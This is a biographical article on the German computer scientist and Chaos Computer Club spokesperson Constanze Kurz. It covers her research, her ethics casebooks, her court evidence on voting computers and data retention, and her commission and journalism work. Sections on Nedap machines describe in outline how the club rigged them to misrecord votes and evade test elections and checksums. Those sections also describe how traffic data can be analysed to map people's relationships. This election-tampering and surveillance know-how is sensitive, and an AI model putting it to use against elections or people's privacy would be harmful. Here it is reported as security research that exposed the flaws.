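# Constanze Kurz: computer scientist, Chaos Computer Club spokesperson and journalist

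## Studies, university posts and the Chaos Computer Club

Constanze Kurz, born in East Berlin in 1974, is a German computer scientist, author and journalist, and an honorary spokesperson of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Europe's largest association of hackers. German judges and members of parliament have repeatedly called on her, a hacker, to explain how surveillance and voting technology works.

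Kurz has usually held a paid post alongside her voluntary role at the club. She worked at two Berlin universities until 2014 and has worked at netzpolitik.org, a news site on digital rights, since 2015. Those who have sought her advice include the Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down German laws. According to *Gewissensbisse* (Class, Coy and colleagues, 2023), a book of ethics cases that Kurz co-edited, she gave the court technical evidence on voting computers, data retention (requiring telecommunications providers to store everyone's connection records for a set period, regardless of suspicion), state trojans (software that police or intelligence services secretly install on a person's device), the law on the foreign intelligence service BND, and the police's use of big data.

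### From economics to computer science

According to a 2015 programme page for *Talking Germany*, from Germany's international broadcaster DW, Kurz's time at a vocational college helped to interest her in technology. She first enrolled in economics, which looked like the sensible choice in the years after reunification, but changed to computer science and specialised in surveillance technology.

*Constanze Kurz*, the Chaos Computer Club's speaker page for its December 2005 congress, lists her as a *wissenschaftliche Mitarbeiterin*, or research assistant, at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. She worked under Professor Wolfgang Coy in the group "Informatik in Bildung und Gesellschaft" (computing in education and society). The group's subjects included digital media, intellectual property, the social history of computing, the teaching of computer science in schools, and ethics. Most of Kurz's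 later writing falls within these subjects.

Kurz held the Humboldt post from 2005 to 2011, according to *Constanze Kurz*, a profile by London Speaker Bureau, which books her for talks. The congress page supports the 2005 start date, and DW's *Germany's Nice Hackers* (2008) shows that she was still a researcher there in June 2008. The agency is the only source for the 2011 end date.

She then moved to the Hochschule für Technik und Wirtschaft (HTW) Berlin, a university of applied sciences, as a research project leader. The *Autorinnen- und Autorenverzeichnis*, the author notes to an anthology from about 2013, lists her at its research centre "Kultur und Informatik" (culture and computing). According to the agency, this post ended in September 2014. DW's page of May 2015 still lists her at HTW, but it also lists her on a parliamentary commission that had finished its work in 2013, so DW was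 probably using an old biography.

One article calls her an *Informatikhochschullehrerin*, a university teacher of computer science. In German academic usage the word normally means a professor, and Kurz has not held a chair at either university. It is accurate to call her a former university researcher with a doctorate. Research assistants in Germany often teach some classes, and Kurz may well have done so, but her biographies mention no courses.

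### Publications and thesis

Kurz's list of academic publications is short, and much of it deals with how people should learn about computing. dblp, the main bibliographic database of computer science, lists two papers with the computer scientist Jochen Koubek among the earliest items in its entry *Constanze Kurz*. They presented "Informatik – Mensch – Gesellschaft im Schulunterricht" (computing, people and society in school lessons) at a conference on computing in schools in 2007. A companion piece on the social dimensions of computing in the classroom followed in the journal *Informatica Didactica* in 2008. That year, the German Informatics Society (GI), the professional body for computer scientists, also included "Informatik, Mensch und Gesellschaft" as a content area in its recommended standards for lower secondary schools. Under these standards, pupils in years 8 to 10 should learn,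 for example, to assess the effects of automation and situations in which people pass on personal data.

The other early papers, written with fellow CCC spokesperson Frank Rieger, came out of the club's investigation of voting computers made by the Dutch firm Nedap. Her 156-page doctoral thesis, *Elektronische Wahlhelfer in der Demokratie* (Humboldt-Universität, 2013), was also about elections. Its full title translates as "Electronic voting aids in democracy: the status quo in political elections", so it surveys the technology in use rather than designing a new system. The library record has no abstract, and the title does not show what she concluded. In 2008, when she was examining whether quality standards could make electronic voting safe, she told DW that all existing systems were open to manipulation.

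Kurz's dblp entry includes a 2016 paper that is very probably not hers. The paper, which has nine co-authors, is about work in small and medium-sized firms during the digital transition. The entry also gives an affiliation with the executive board of IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, in Frankfurt. By 2016 Kurz was a journalist in Berlin, and none of her biographies mentions a union post. She shares no other publication in the entry with any of the nine co-authors. The most likely explanation is that dblp merged two people with the same name, as bibliographic databases sometimes do. Without better evidence, neither the paper nor the affiliation should be counted as part of her career.

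### Gewissensbits

Her longest-running academic project is Gewissensbits, a column of fictional ethics cases from working life in computing, each told as a short story with questions at the end. The name is a pun on *Gewissensbisse*, German for pangs of conscience. The column grew out of the GI's group on computing and ethics, which Kurz joined in 2003, according to the London Speaker Bureau. It started in August 2009 in the society's journal *Informatik Spektrum* with a case on biometrics, which Kurz wrote with four colleagues. In 2023 it moved to the society's magazine *.inf*.

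The series' own list names her as a co-author of 23 cases up to December 2025. She wrote ten with the computer scientist and philosopher Stefan Ullrich and nine with Debora Weber-Wulff, a professor of media computing in Berlin. The titles reflect her interest in spyware, drones, profiling, sensitive health data, smart wristbands and voluntary DNA collection. She co-wrote 17 of the 50 cases in the 2023 book.

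The introduction to that book describes a short case in which Ceyda leads a development team that is running out of time. Some special functions are unfinished, and the testing phase has already lost part of its schedule. The product is a prestige project for the firm. The story ends when Ceyda has to decide whether to release an immature beta version.

The book's advice for schools is adapted from an article that Kurz published with Weber-Wulff and the computer scientist Christina Class in 2020, so she helped write the method as well as the cases. Class and colleagues recommend at least ninety minutes. The teacher spends no more than fifteen minutes introducing ethics in computing and then forms groups of three to five. Everyone reads the printed case alone for fifteen or twenty minutes. The teacher may hold back the discussion questions at first so that pupils have to find the ethical problems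 themselves. Each group then discusses the case for about half an hour and has to produce something, usually a poster that presents the case and outlines a possible solution. The groups each take about five minutes to explain their posters.

The poster matters because it makes pupils decide. The editors have repeatedly seen pupils assume that a case has an easy solution, then find that the others in their group have a quite different one in mind. In Ceyda's case, one pupil might delay the launch until the tests are complete, while another might ship the beta with a clear warning to customers. They then have to explain the drawbacks of each choice and who would bear them. For universities, the editors suggest a variant in which each group argues only from one character's position before the whole class compares the results. This would suit a longer version of the story that also included the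 perspective of Ceyda's employer.

The editors deliberately left out an answer key. They argue that ethical insight, unlike the solution to an equation, does not exist until people discuss a case with one another, and that no algorithm can shorten that process. They still hold that some answers are unacceptable, because immoral conduct exists, all discussion starts from the inviolability of human dignity, and a group must take account of the law and the people affected. They also cite the GI's ethical guidelines, which require computer scientists to draw attention to abuses at work even where legal agreements stand in the way. By that standard, Ceyda could not stay silent about a dangerous defect merely because her contract required it.

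The editors tried the cases out in secondary schools, at universities and at professional conferences, and report good experiences. A seminar at the Technical University of Munich that uses the format has twelve places and has drawn up to 350 applicants. Those figures are good evidence of demand, but they do not measure whether students reason any better afterwards.

In the same introduction, Kurz and her seven co-editors object to the common phrase that a computer "decides" over life and death, a view that bears on her other work. They argue that a program runs on certain inputs and a person then interprets the result. In their opinion, computer science far too often overlooks the difference between calculating and deciding.

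### The Chaos Computer Club and its spokespersons

The CCC began in West Berlin in 1981, at a meeting in the offices of the newspaper *Die Tageszeitung*. It became famous three years later, when members exploited a flaw in Bildschirmtext, the post office's online service, which the operator insisted was safe. They charged a Hamburg bank 134,000 marks in the club's favour and returned the money the next day in front of the press. The club has since used the same approach many times, finding a weakness, demonstrating it in public and drawing a political conclusion.

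In March 2008, early in Kurz's time as spokesperson, the club targeted biometric passports. DW reported that club members took a glass that the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, had used at a panel discussion and recreated his fingerprint with glue, a digital camera and a photocopier. They then posted the instructions online. DW did not say that Kurz took part.

The Chaos Computer Club (CCC) is a registered association with its seat in Hamburg. Its statutes, as amended in June 2018, commit it to public education about new technology and call for a new human right to worldwide, unhindered communication. Its highest body is the general assembly, which normally meets every two years and elects five unpaid board members for two-year terms. Members may vote for as many candidates for a post as they like. Much of the club's life takes place in regional groups called Erfa circles, from the German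 for exchange of experience. A circle that wants to go public on a matter of more than regional interest must first clear it with the board. The CCC's *Protokoll der Mitgliederversammlung des CCC e.V* (2016), the minutes of an assembly in Hanover, records 27 such circles, 27 looser local meet-ups and an attendance of about a hundred voting members.

The Chaos Computer Club's membership grew during Kurz's time there, from around 2,000 in 2008, according to DW, to 7,858 in May 2023, according to the lobby register of the Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023). The club declared lobbying costs of no more than 10,000 euros for 2022.

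The club's statutes create no office of spokesperson, and the role does not carry a seat on the board. "Honorary" translates *ehrenamtlich*, which means voluntary and unpaid. In the 2023 register entry, the club named five board members and three lobbyists. Kurz was in neither group, though her fellow spokesperson Rieger was one of the lobbyists. Her authority as spokesperson rests on the club's willingness to have her speak for it and on her knowledge of the subject.

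The club's spokespeople explain its findings and argue its case to journalists, politicians and the club's own public. In the 2008 DW article, Kurz called the sale of stolen data to the Soviet KGB by hackers from the club's circle in the 1980s "an absolute transgression", and distinguished hackers from "crackers", who break into systems for money. Deutsche Telekom was then under investigation for tracking calls between executives and journalists, and the maximum fine was 300,000 euros. Kurz said that a company of that size could pay it out of petty cash, and demanded that those responsible face prison. She doubted that the state would police such firms properly, since it wanted their data for itself.

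She also gave a historical reason for German strictness about data. Punch-card machines had helped the Nazi state sort people by racial characteristics and so prepare the Holocaust, and Germans had also experienced surveillance in East Germany. When Privacy International, a campaign group in London, ranked Germany seventh for privacy, she replied that the ranking compared laws on paper and that in practice Germany was the "world champion" of telephone tapping. Her distinction between law and practice is fair, but the article gives no figures to support the claim about tapping.

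That article, dated 24 June 2008, also provides the earliest firm date for her as spokesperson. The congress page of December 2005 lists only her university post, which suggests that she took on the role between those dates. She has kept it alongside every paid job since. According to pretalx's speaker page *Constanze Kurz*, she and four others presented the club's review of the year at its December 2018 congress. The session lasted two hours and twenty minutes and covered biometric video surveillance, house searches, police laws and state trojans.

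## Voting computers and evidence to the Federal Constitutional Court

Kurz's best-documented technical work before 2010 is her part in the Chaos Computer Club's investigation of Nedap voting computers. She wrote the report, dated 30 May 2007, with Rieger and the Dutch hacker Rop Gonggrijp. *Beschreibung und Auswertung der Untersuchungen an NEDAP-Wahlcomputern* described how the club and a Dutch foundation called "We do not trust voting computers" had taken the machines apart and rigged them. It credited twenty other contributors, including Kurz's professor, Wolfgang Coy, but does not show which steps Kurz carried out herself.

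### Rigging a Nedap machine

A Nedap machine is a simple computer with hardware typical of the late 1980s. The voter presses a key beneath a printed sheet of candidates and then a confirmation key. The machine stores each vote as a separate entry in a removable memory module. When the poll closes, it adds up the entries and prints the totals. Officials usually take the module to the election office and read it there with a PC program.

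The manufacturers refused to publish the source code, the human-readable version of the program, because they considered it a trade secret. The team instead copied the program from the machine's two memory chips and used a commercial tool, IDA Pro, to turn it back into readable code. The program was little more than an electronic tally sheet, and Kurz and colleagues found nothing in it worth protecting. They concluded that secrecy hindered independent examiners far more than it would hinder a fraudster.

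Jan Groenendaal, whose company wrote the software, had said that he would like to see proof that his machine could play chess. He called it a "dedicated special purpose machine", built only for elections. The team adapted an existing chess program, leaving out its endgame library to save memory, and laid a magnetic board over the voting keys. Players entered a move by pressing a piece down on its square, and the computer's reply appeared on the voter's display. This showed that the machine could run a completely new program, and anyone able to load one could also load a program to steal votes.

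The team then wrote such a program. They kept most of the original and inserted jumps to their own code at critical points. The attacker sets the name of a favoured party in advance, and the program looks up that party's key in the memory module. In the simpler version, a voter chooses party A and sees A on the display, while the machine stores a vote for party B. The more elaborate version holds back the votes until the poll closes, then stores a set of votes that gives the favoured party a percentage fixed before election day. This took only a few days' work.

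Nedap recommended test elections as a safeguard, so the team designed the program to detect them. It checked for signs such as many votes in a short time, or someone switching the machine on, off and on again. If it found them, it stored and printed the true result. A machine could therefore pass a test election and still falsify the real one.

The machine also displayed checksums, numbers calculated from the contents of the chips, for officials to compare with a printed list. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), the federal institute that tested the machines, had argued that this comparison could expose altered software. But the software calculates the checksums, so a rigged version can display the expected numbers. CCC observers in Cottbus, Neuss and other towns never saw polling officials make the comparison.

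### Seals, certification and insiders

The attack required tools costing less than 500 euros to remove, read and program the chips, and a new pair of chips cost about 10 euros. After brief training, a person with little technical skill could swap the chips in under five minutes, and practised attackers needed about one. Nedap had recently switched to chips that could be programmed only once, to stop anyone overwriting the software. An attacker could still replace them with prepared chips, which was quicker than overwriting them.

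The physical protection was poor too. The keys cost about a euro each and fitted every machine of the same type. On the German machines, a printed paper sticker sealed the case around the electronics. A seal is useful only if someone checks it against a record of its serial number, position and signature. The club's observers saw no such checks, and some stickers had no signature. Kurz and colleagues did not think better seals would solve the problem. They cited an American study of 244 types of seal, all of which the researchers had defeated or forged within minutes.

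For official certification, the PTB tested only sample machines, under guidelines it had developed with Nedap. The authorities relied on Nedap's declaration that the machines used in polling stations matched the sample. The PTB did not test the PC program that officials used to calculate the final result.

The interior ministry maintained that secure storage would keep attackers away. Kurz and colleagues replied that the most likely attackers were insiders, who already had access. Every case of election fraud they knew of had involved insiders. Council staff handled the machines with little supervision, and a co-worker assigned to watch them could not tell sabotage from maintenance.

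Their example came from Landerd in the Netherlands, where a polling officer who was also a candidate won a surprising number of votes in March 2006. Voters' statements suggested that he had not told them to press the confirmation key. This would have let him cancel their choices and enter his own. The machines had kept no record that could establish what had happened, and a court acquitted him at first instance for lack of evidence.

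The team examined the Dutch ES3B model, while German towns used the ESD1 and ESD2, so they relied on a Dutch testing body's report on the models' similarity to apply their results to Germany. They planned but did not carry out their most sophisticated attack, which would replace a chip with a lookalike containing a hidden processor. They estimated that it would take one person six months and cost tens of thousands of euros. The report proves that someone could rig a Nedap machine cheaply, but it contains no evidence that anyone had rigged a German election. It concludes only that nobody could rule out with certainty that the 2005 Bundestag election had been manipulated.

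Kurz and colleagues recommended staying with pen and paper. They would accept a computer count only as a provisional result, with paper ballots that any voter could ask officials to recount. They pointed out that even in East Germany, citizens had uncovered election fraud by watching the counts in polling stations and adding up the results, which they could not have done if computers had counted the votes.

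### The 2009 judgment

About two million people voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 Bundestag election, and two voters took their objections to the Federal Constitutional Court. The CCC submitted a statement to the court based on the investigation. The judges summarised it at some length in their ruling of 3 March 2009, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 3. März 2009* (2009), including the five-minute chip swap and the percentage fixed in advance. They credited the club but did not name Kurz. The two experts the judges heard in October 2008 were Jörn Müller-Quade and Melanie Volkamer, both from research institutes for IT security.

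The interior ministry told the court that the club overrated technical security. It argued that no election was completely safe from fraud and that paper and postal votes were in theory about as easy to manipulate. The judges did not have to decide who was right about the Nedap machines, and they expressly left open whether the machines met the technical regulations.

The ruling rests on the public nature of elections, a principle the court derived from the constitution's rules on democracy and voting. Citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special knowledge. The Nedap machines failed this test because they stored votes only electronically. A voter could see a confirmation on the display but could not tell what the machine had recorded. The printed totals did not solve this, since they showed only the result of a calculation that nobody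 could follow.

Security was still part of the judges' reasoning. They insisted on public checks partly because tampering with voting computers could have a large effect for relatively little effort, and a single software error could affect every machine. This closely resembles the club's argument, although the judges did not cite the club at that point. The complainants had also relied on the public nature of elections from the start, and one of them had filed his objection in October 2005, before the investigation began. The club's evidence therefore probably strengthened the case for the principle but was not its source.

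The court went further than critics who wanted the source code published, holding that neither official testing nor publication of the code could replace checks by citizens, since only specialists could assess such material. The judges declared both the use of the machines and the federal regulation that had allowed it unconstitutional, because the regulation did not ensure effective public checks. They let the 2005 election stand because they had seen no sign of malfunction or manipulation.

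The judgment does not ban electronic voting. The Federal Constitutional Court gave the example of a machine that prints each vote on paper for the voter to check and keeps the paper for a recount. Scanners that count marked ballot papers are also possible. The judges did not decide whether other technical methods could meet the standard.

Supporters of verifiable electronic voting think the court's ruling could allow it. In one common design, the system publishes all the encrypted votes and gives each voter a code for finding their own. Anyone can then use a separate program to check the announced total against the published votes. The voting software could still contain errors or malicious code, but the checks should reveal a false result.

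Cryptographic voting systems have difficulty meeting the requirement that citizens need no special knowledge to check an election. Voters can easily look up a code, but understanding why a matching code proves that the system counted their vote correctly requires cryptography. Most would have to take an expert's word for it, which is very close to the trust in specialists that the court rejected when it discussed source code. A cryptographic system that also kept paper ballots would have a much better chance of meeting the standard.

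### The statement on data retention

Kurz had a more direct role in the next case, which concerned the German data retention law in force from January 2008. The law set a storage period of six months for traffic data: who communicated with whom, when, for how long and from where, but not the content. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs zur Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, dated 9 June 2009, Kurz and Rieger (2009) explained to the court on the club's behalf what an analyst could learn from this data.

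They divided the stored information into three kinds:

- connection records, which show who communicated with whom and for how long
- the circumstances of the communication, above all its location
- customer records, which identify the people behind the numbers and addresses

The customer records tie the rest together, because they turn a list of numbers into a list of people.

An analyst starts with one person and lists all their contacts, then retrieves the contacts' own records and looks for links among them. The analyst can repeat this for the contacts' contacts. Software then sorts each relationship by features such as how many times a month the two people communicate, for how long, and who usually calls whom. Calls in the evening and at weekends suggest a private relationship. If one incoming call regularly sets off the same series of outgoing calls, the group may have a chain of command.

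Kurz and Rieger warned that traffic data could expose political groups. The person who holds an environmental group together, for example, is often someone in the background rather than its spokesperson. Traffic data can reveal that person to an outsider, who could then weaken the group by obstructing them.

In one of their examples, a woman emails a lawyer. Her provider stores the two email addresses and the time, but not the message. The lawyer's customer record or website shows that he specialises in family law. Over the following days, her telephone records show calls to several estate agents. An analyst could predict from this that she is planning to leave her husband, without reading her email or listening to her calls. The prediction could also be wrong, since the same records would fit a woman who was helping her sister through a divorce. She would then have lost her privacy and been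 misjudged as well.

To connect a call, a mobile network needs only the phone's "location area", a group of up to several dozen radio cells. But the law required providers to record the individual cell, which in a city narrowed the location to a few blocks. Repeated location records show where people live and work, and which of them attended the same demonstration.

The police could also request the data of everyone who had used a particular cell at a particular time. In the countryside, a cell can cover many square kilometres. Kurz and Rieger described drivers whose phones had connected to a village's cell as they passed on the motorway, and who then had to explain to investigators why they had been in a village they had never heard of. Truthfully denying it would make them look more suspicious.

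They also doubted that private companies could keep such data safe, citing weak security at network operators, backdoors in software and the problems of small providers. Telephone tapping already had similar problems. Providers had about six hours to set up a tap, and many smaller ones could not keep qualified staff available around the clock, so they gave the work to outside contractors, who received privileged access to their systems. The provider often saw only quarterly statistics and could not check whether each tap was lawful.

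### The 2010 judgment and later cases

The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 2 March 2010, *BVerfGE 125, 260*, lists Kurz among the experts who answered the court's questions in writing and among those who spoke at the hearing on 15 December 2009. The other experts included the computer scientists Felix Freiling and Andreas Pfitzmann.

The experts' clearest influence was on data security. They had suggested a range of safeguards, and the judges concluded that four of them were in principle necessary:

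- storing the retained data separately from other data
- strong encryption
- secure access controls, such as requiring two people to approve access
- tamper-proof logs of every access and deletion

The judges attributed these ideas to the experts as a group, so there is no basis for crediting Kurz with any one of them.

Other passages resemble her statement with Rieger. The judges accepted that traffic data could reveal political affiliations, personal weaknesses and the internal structure of groups. They noted that simply being in the wrong radio cell could expose someone to an investigation, and that small providers could offer only limited protection against abuse. They also wrote that blanket storage could create "a diffusely threatening feeling of being watched". They did not cite Kurz and Rieger for any of this, and other participants may have made the same points.

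The court ruled that the storage duty and the rules on using the data were void. It also struck down criminal investigators' power to obtain data stored under that duty, and ordered the deletion of data that providers had collected for the authorities but not yet handed over.

The Federal Constitutional Court did not prohibit data retention itself, although Kurz and Rieger had questioned whether the state should have such a comprehensive view of people's relationships at all. It ruled that six months of storage was not unconstitutional in itself, though it was at the upper limit. Private companies had to hold the data, and the law had to set strict rules for security and use. Investigators would need specific facts pointing to a serious crime, and the police and intelligence services would need evidence of a concrete danger to, for example, someone's life. The judges rejected the main alternative,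 in which providers preserve data only once a suspicion arises, because they considered it less effective. The complainants won the case, but parliament could still pass a new data retention law.

Germany passed a new data retention law in 2015, a year after the European Court of Justice had struck down the EU directive behind the first one. The new law required providers to store most traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. The regulator suspended enforcement in 2017, and in 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the storage duty violated EU law. The parties that formed a government in 2025 agreed on a narrower duty to store IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, for three months. The 2010 judgment had already set looser conditions for using stored data to identify the owner of an IP address.

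The ethics casebook that Kurz co-edited is the source for her evidence in later cases, such as the one on state trojans, where the club could draw on its own 2011 analysis of such a trojan. The casebook is a good source for her having taken part, but weaker than the 2010 judgment, in which the judges themselves listed her as an expert.

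## The Bundestag commission, the newspaper column and the books, 2010–2014

Two days after the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the data retention law in March 2010, the Bundestag voted unanimously to set up an Enquete commission on "the internet and digital society". An Enquete commission is a temporary body in which members of parliament and outside experts study a subject and report on it. Kurz, who had just given evidence in the data retention case, became one of its 17 experts and served until it finished in spring 2013.

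### How the commission worked

The parliamentary groups nominated the experts. The governing CDU/CSU and FDP chose nine, the SPD four, and the Greens and Die Linke two each. Die Linke, the most left-wing party in the Bundestag, nominated Kurz and Annette Mühlberg, a specialist in internet governance at the trade union ver.di. According to the commission's final report, *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2013), the experts had almost the same standing as the members of parliament. They voted and attended the parliamentary groups' internal meetings.

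The 17 members of parliament were divided between the parties in the same way, so the coalition side had 18 votes and the opposition side 16. If one coalition expert was absent and another changed sides, the opposition would win 17 to 16. Hubertus Gersdorf, a law professor nominated by the FDP, recalled an early session at which one expert was ill and another voted with the opposition. The commission adjourned on procedural grounds, and outsiders suspected a trick. Gersdorf later proposed that the experts vote separately, so that nobody had to vote against their convictions.

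Most of the work took place in twelve project groups, which met 179 times, while the full commission held 20 sessions. A member would draft a text for the group to discuss, amend or reject, and the full commission then voted on the group's report. Each report described the current situation and made recommendations to parliament. Together the reports contained about 2,000 pages and some 400 recommendations, according to the journalist Monika Ermert (2013) in *Deutsche Netzpolitik*.

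Members could join a project group without having a vote in it. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe Zugang, Struktur und Sicherheit im Netz* lists Kurz as one of nine voting members of the group on access, structure and security. Another 19 people, including Mühlberg, took part without a vote. Kurz was a non-voting member of the group on media literacy, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe Medienkompetenz*. Die Linke had one vote in each group and gave its media literacy vote to Petra Sitte, a member of parliament. The coalition side had five of the nine votes in both groups.

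### The "18th expert"

In the debate that launched the commission, the CDU politician Michael Kretschmer suggested adding the knowledgeable citizen as an imaginary 18th expert alongside the 17 real ones. Every parliamentary group welcomed the idea. In September 2010 the commission unanimously approved a plan for an online platform where the public could comment on drafts, write their own proposals and vote.

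The Bundestag's Council of Elders, which manages parliament's internal affairs, rejected the plan in January 2011 because of the cost and the time needed to build the platform into parliament's website. Five of the commission's experts, one nominated by each parliamentary group, then offered to run it with the association Liquid Democracy on an outside server at no charge. The commission accepted, and the site opened on 24 February 2011. It used Adhocracy, an open-source program for online participation.

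Anyone could register with a user name and an email address. Users could propose a recommendation or a change to a project group's paper, and others could comment on it and vote it up or down. The media literacy group took two of its twelve final recommendations word for word from the platform. The group on standards and free software received 30 proposals from 17 people and printed them all in its report, but none won a majority.

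By the end, just over 3,250 people had registered, fewer than the commission had hoped, and many votes attracted only a handful of participants. One project group invited the public to write a whole chapter and received four proposals.

Kurz helped write a short supplement to the final report, explaining what had gone wrong. Three other experts, Alvar Freude, Markus Beckedahl and the activist padeluun, signed it with her, as did the three opposition groups. They wrote that the project groups had often published drafts only after their members had agreed on the wording, which left the public little chance to influence the texts. They also admitted that they had failed to interest the media in the platform.

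In her own interview for the report, Kurz said that the members already produced more proposals than they could easily handle and could not manage a flood of outside suggestions as well. Earlier publication would not have solved this problem. She nevertheless called the procedure in the group on democracy and the state exemplary. She had followed that group only through the platform and emailed papers, so she had tried something close to the 18th expert's role herself.

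Although she was a hacker who researched online participation, she also sympathised with politicians who were sceptical of it. She had long been asking what makes such participation legitimate and how far it should go. She said she understood the elected members' reservations very well and wished they would defend them more confidently.

### Her verdict and the argument about staff

Kurz gave the interview on 17 January 2013. She viewed the commission positively overall, though she had expected it to spend more time shaping future technology policy and less describing the present. Its members often struggled to compromise on recommendations, most visibly on net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all data alike. The coalition wanted to leave it to the market and the opposition wanted a law, so the report printed both positions.

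The party discipline surprised Kurz, who had assumed that the discussions would be more open and less tactical. Experts sat with the groups that had nominated them, and those on the coalition side usually voted as a block. Kurz had agreed with Die Linke at the start that she could depart from its line. She disliked having lobbyists among the experts, although it let her watch up close how they worked with politicians.

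Her opinion of the politicians improved. She found that most of those on the commission had put in a lot of time and come well prepared, and that many clichés about professional politicians were wrong. But she was at times indignant at how little attention some of them paid to the invited speakers at public hearings. She thought the descriptive parts of the reports were very good. A voter who read the majority and minority opinions side by side could see where the parties differed.

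Others on the opposition side complained about a lack of staff. Halina Wawzyniak (2013), in *Ein Netz für alle*, wrote that some industry representatives had several employees to help them, while Kurz and Mühlberg had none. Wawzyniak, a member of parliament for Die Linke, was hardly neutral, but an account from an expert on the other side supports hers. Bernhard Rohleder, managing director of the IT industry association BITKOM, said he had formed an internal team of specialists to support him. Even so, the commission took about two days of his week.

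Beckedahl, the founder of Kurz's later employer netzpolitik.org, said staff mattered because experts were expected to supply a lot of text, and those with a lobbying organisation behind them could have employees write it. On one occasion more than 600 pages arrived on a Friday afternoon for a vote on Monday. An expert working alone could not read that much in a weekend, let alone draft amendments.

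Wawzyniak considered most of the recommendations friendly to industry and blamed the coalition's majority and its choice of experts. The majority probably mattered more than the staff, because a united coalition, with 18 of the 34 votes, could pass its recommendations however well the opposition had prepared. Extra staff would have made more difference to the descriptive chapters, where members sought wording everyone could accept. Wawzyniak listed successes in those chapters and elsewhere, including a fairly clear rejection of state surveillance plans and support for free access to research.

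Several members valued the results highly. Rohleder thought the descriptive chapters were often the best accounts available, even on net neutrality, where he conceded that he might have been dogmatic. Wolf-Dieter Ring, a regulator responsible for protecting young people in the media, had previously clashed with Freude, who campaigned against blocking websites, but in the media literacy group they worked out a paper together that passed unanimously. Jeanette Hofmann, a political scientist nominated by the Greens, called several reports excellent but said that some members had voted against their convictions and that the reports would otherwise have turned out differently.

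The commission also recommended a permanent committee on internet policy, and the Bundestag set one up in 2014. The commission's other recommendations had no legal force. Shortly after the commission finished, Deutsche Telekom announced internet tariffs with a data limit that would not apply to the company's own services. Wawzyniak saw this as the kind of unequal treatment that a net neutrality law would have prevented.

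### The newspaper column and the state trojan

While she sat on the commission, Kurz also wrote a column called "Aus dem Maschinenraum" (from the engine room) for the culture section of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), one of Germany's leading conservative newspapers. The column is usually dated 2010 to 2019, but the final year is uncertain because a 2020 profile of Kurz by the Elevate festival still mentioned it in the present tense. The festival may have reused an old biography.

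Frank Schirrmacher, the FAZ publisher responsible for the culture section, had turned the section into a workshop for criticism of the digital age, according to the foreword to the anthology *Reclaim Autonomy*. He wanted writers from technology and science to help explain the present alongside the usual critics and philosophers, so a hacker fit in there better than the paper's politics might suggest. The foreword includes Kurz in his wider circle, with the technology critic Evgeny Morozov and the former interior minister Gerhart Baum.

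That connection became important in October 2011, when the club published its analysis of a state trojan, spyware that the police were supposed to use to intercept internet calls before a suspect's computer encrypted them. The Federal Constitutional Court had ruled in 2008 that such software must be technically limited to ongoing communications, because a computer holds so much else about a person's life.

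The club found that the program could do much more than this. It could take screenshots, and it had a hidden function for loading further programs over the internet and running them. With the right additional program, an operator could have searched the hard disk, planted files or switched on the microphone.

The program also did not check who was sending it commands, so a stranger could have taken over an infected computer. The club demonstrated this by writing its own control software. The weakness affected the evidence as well as the suspect's privacy, because if outsiders could place files on a computer, a court could not be sure who had put them there.

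The FAZ's Sunday edition devoted much of its culture section to the story and printed pages of the program's code. Few readers could have followed the code, but printing it made the point that a police power now depended on technical details almost nobody had checked. Rieger wrote the explanatory article. Bavaria's interior minister confirmed that his state's police had used the software but insisted they had acted within the law.

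As a spokesperson, Kurz helped present the findings to the public. The club published the analysis of the program under its own name, so the work should not be credited to her.

### "Die Datenfresser" and "Arbeitsfrei"

Kurz and Rieger also wrote two popular books together. The first, *Die Datenfresser* (the data eaters), came out in 2011. According to its subtitle, it explains how internet companies and the state swallow up people's personal data and how people can regain control of it.

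The book's argument about commercial services is much the same as the one the two had made to the Federal Constitutional Court about telephone records. A single search or purchase reveals little, but a company that combines thousands of them can build a detailed profile and sell access to the person it describes. Users of a free service therefore give up information in exchange for it without being able to judge what that information is worth. The state can benefit too, because investigators can request data that a company has collected for advertising.

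Kurz and Rieger wanted readers to be more careful about what they disclose, for instance by giving companies less data and using pseudonyms. The advice is sensible, but a person who stays off a social network can still appear in the address books that friends upload to it. Individual caution also can't prevent records that the law requires, so the two argued for political limits as well.

*Arbeitsfrei* (2013) is about machines that replace human work. The title can mean both "off work" and "free of work". Kurz and Rieger started with a loaf of bread and traced its production through the farm, the mill and the industrial bakery. At each stage, machines now do work that once needed many people. A combine harvester replaces a whole village's harvest workers, and a modern mill can run with very few staff. The remaining workers mostly supervise, repair and plan.

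The later chapters cover work that people still largely did themselves, such as driving, warehouse work and routine office tasks. The two expected software to take over mental work much as machinery had taken over physical work. They did not want to stop this, since many of the jobs were hard, dull or dangerous, but they were concerned about who would receive the gains.

As a remedy, Kurz and Rieger wanted the state to raise less of its money from labour and more from the profits of automation, so that the whole of society would benefit from machines doing more of the work. Germany pays for much of its welfare system through contributions on wages. When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, those contributions disappear and the firm keeps the savings.

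The proposal would be hard to apply, because almost every firm uses software and it is difficult to say which profits come from automation. A high tax could also discourage investment that would make the country richer. The book's examples show more clearly how jobs disappear than how new ones arise. Employment in Germany rose from about 42 million people in 2013 to about 46 million in 2024, so automation did not reduce the total number of jobs in that period. The argument about fairness could still hold, since wages and profits can grow at very different rates even when nearly everyone has work. The employment figures also don't show what happens once software can do most office work, which was still a distant prospect when the book appeared.

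### Prizes

On 12 May 2012 Kurz, Rieger and the club received the Werner Holtfort Prize for their commitment to civil and human rights. The prize came with 5,000 euros and is named after a lawyer who helped found an association of left-leaning lawyers. In its reasons, quoted in the legal blog post *Bürgerrechtspreis für den CCC, Constanze Kurz und Frank Rieger* (2012), the foundation honoured the club for years of work against excessive surveillance by the state and companies, most recently its exposure of the state trojans. It praised Kurz and Rieger for explaining these subjects in talks that anyone could understand, and noted that the Federal Constitutional Court now consulted them as critical experts.

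Kurz's biographies also list a Theodor Heuss Medal for 2013. The medal is named after West Germany's first president and recognises civic commitment to democracy.

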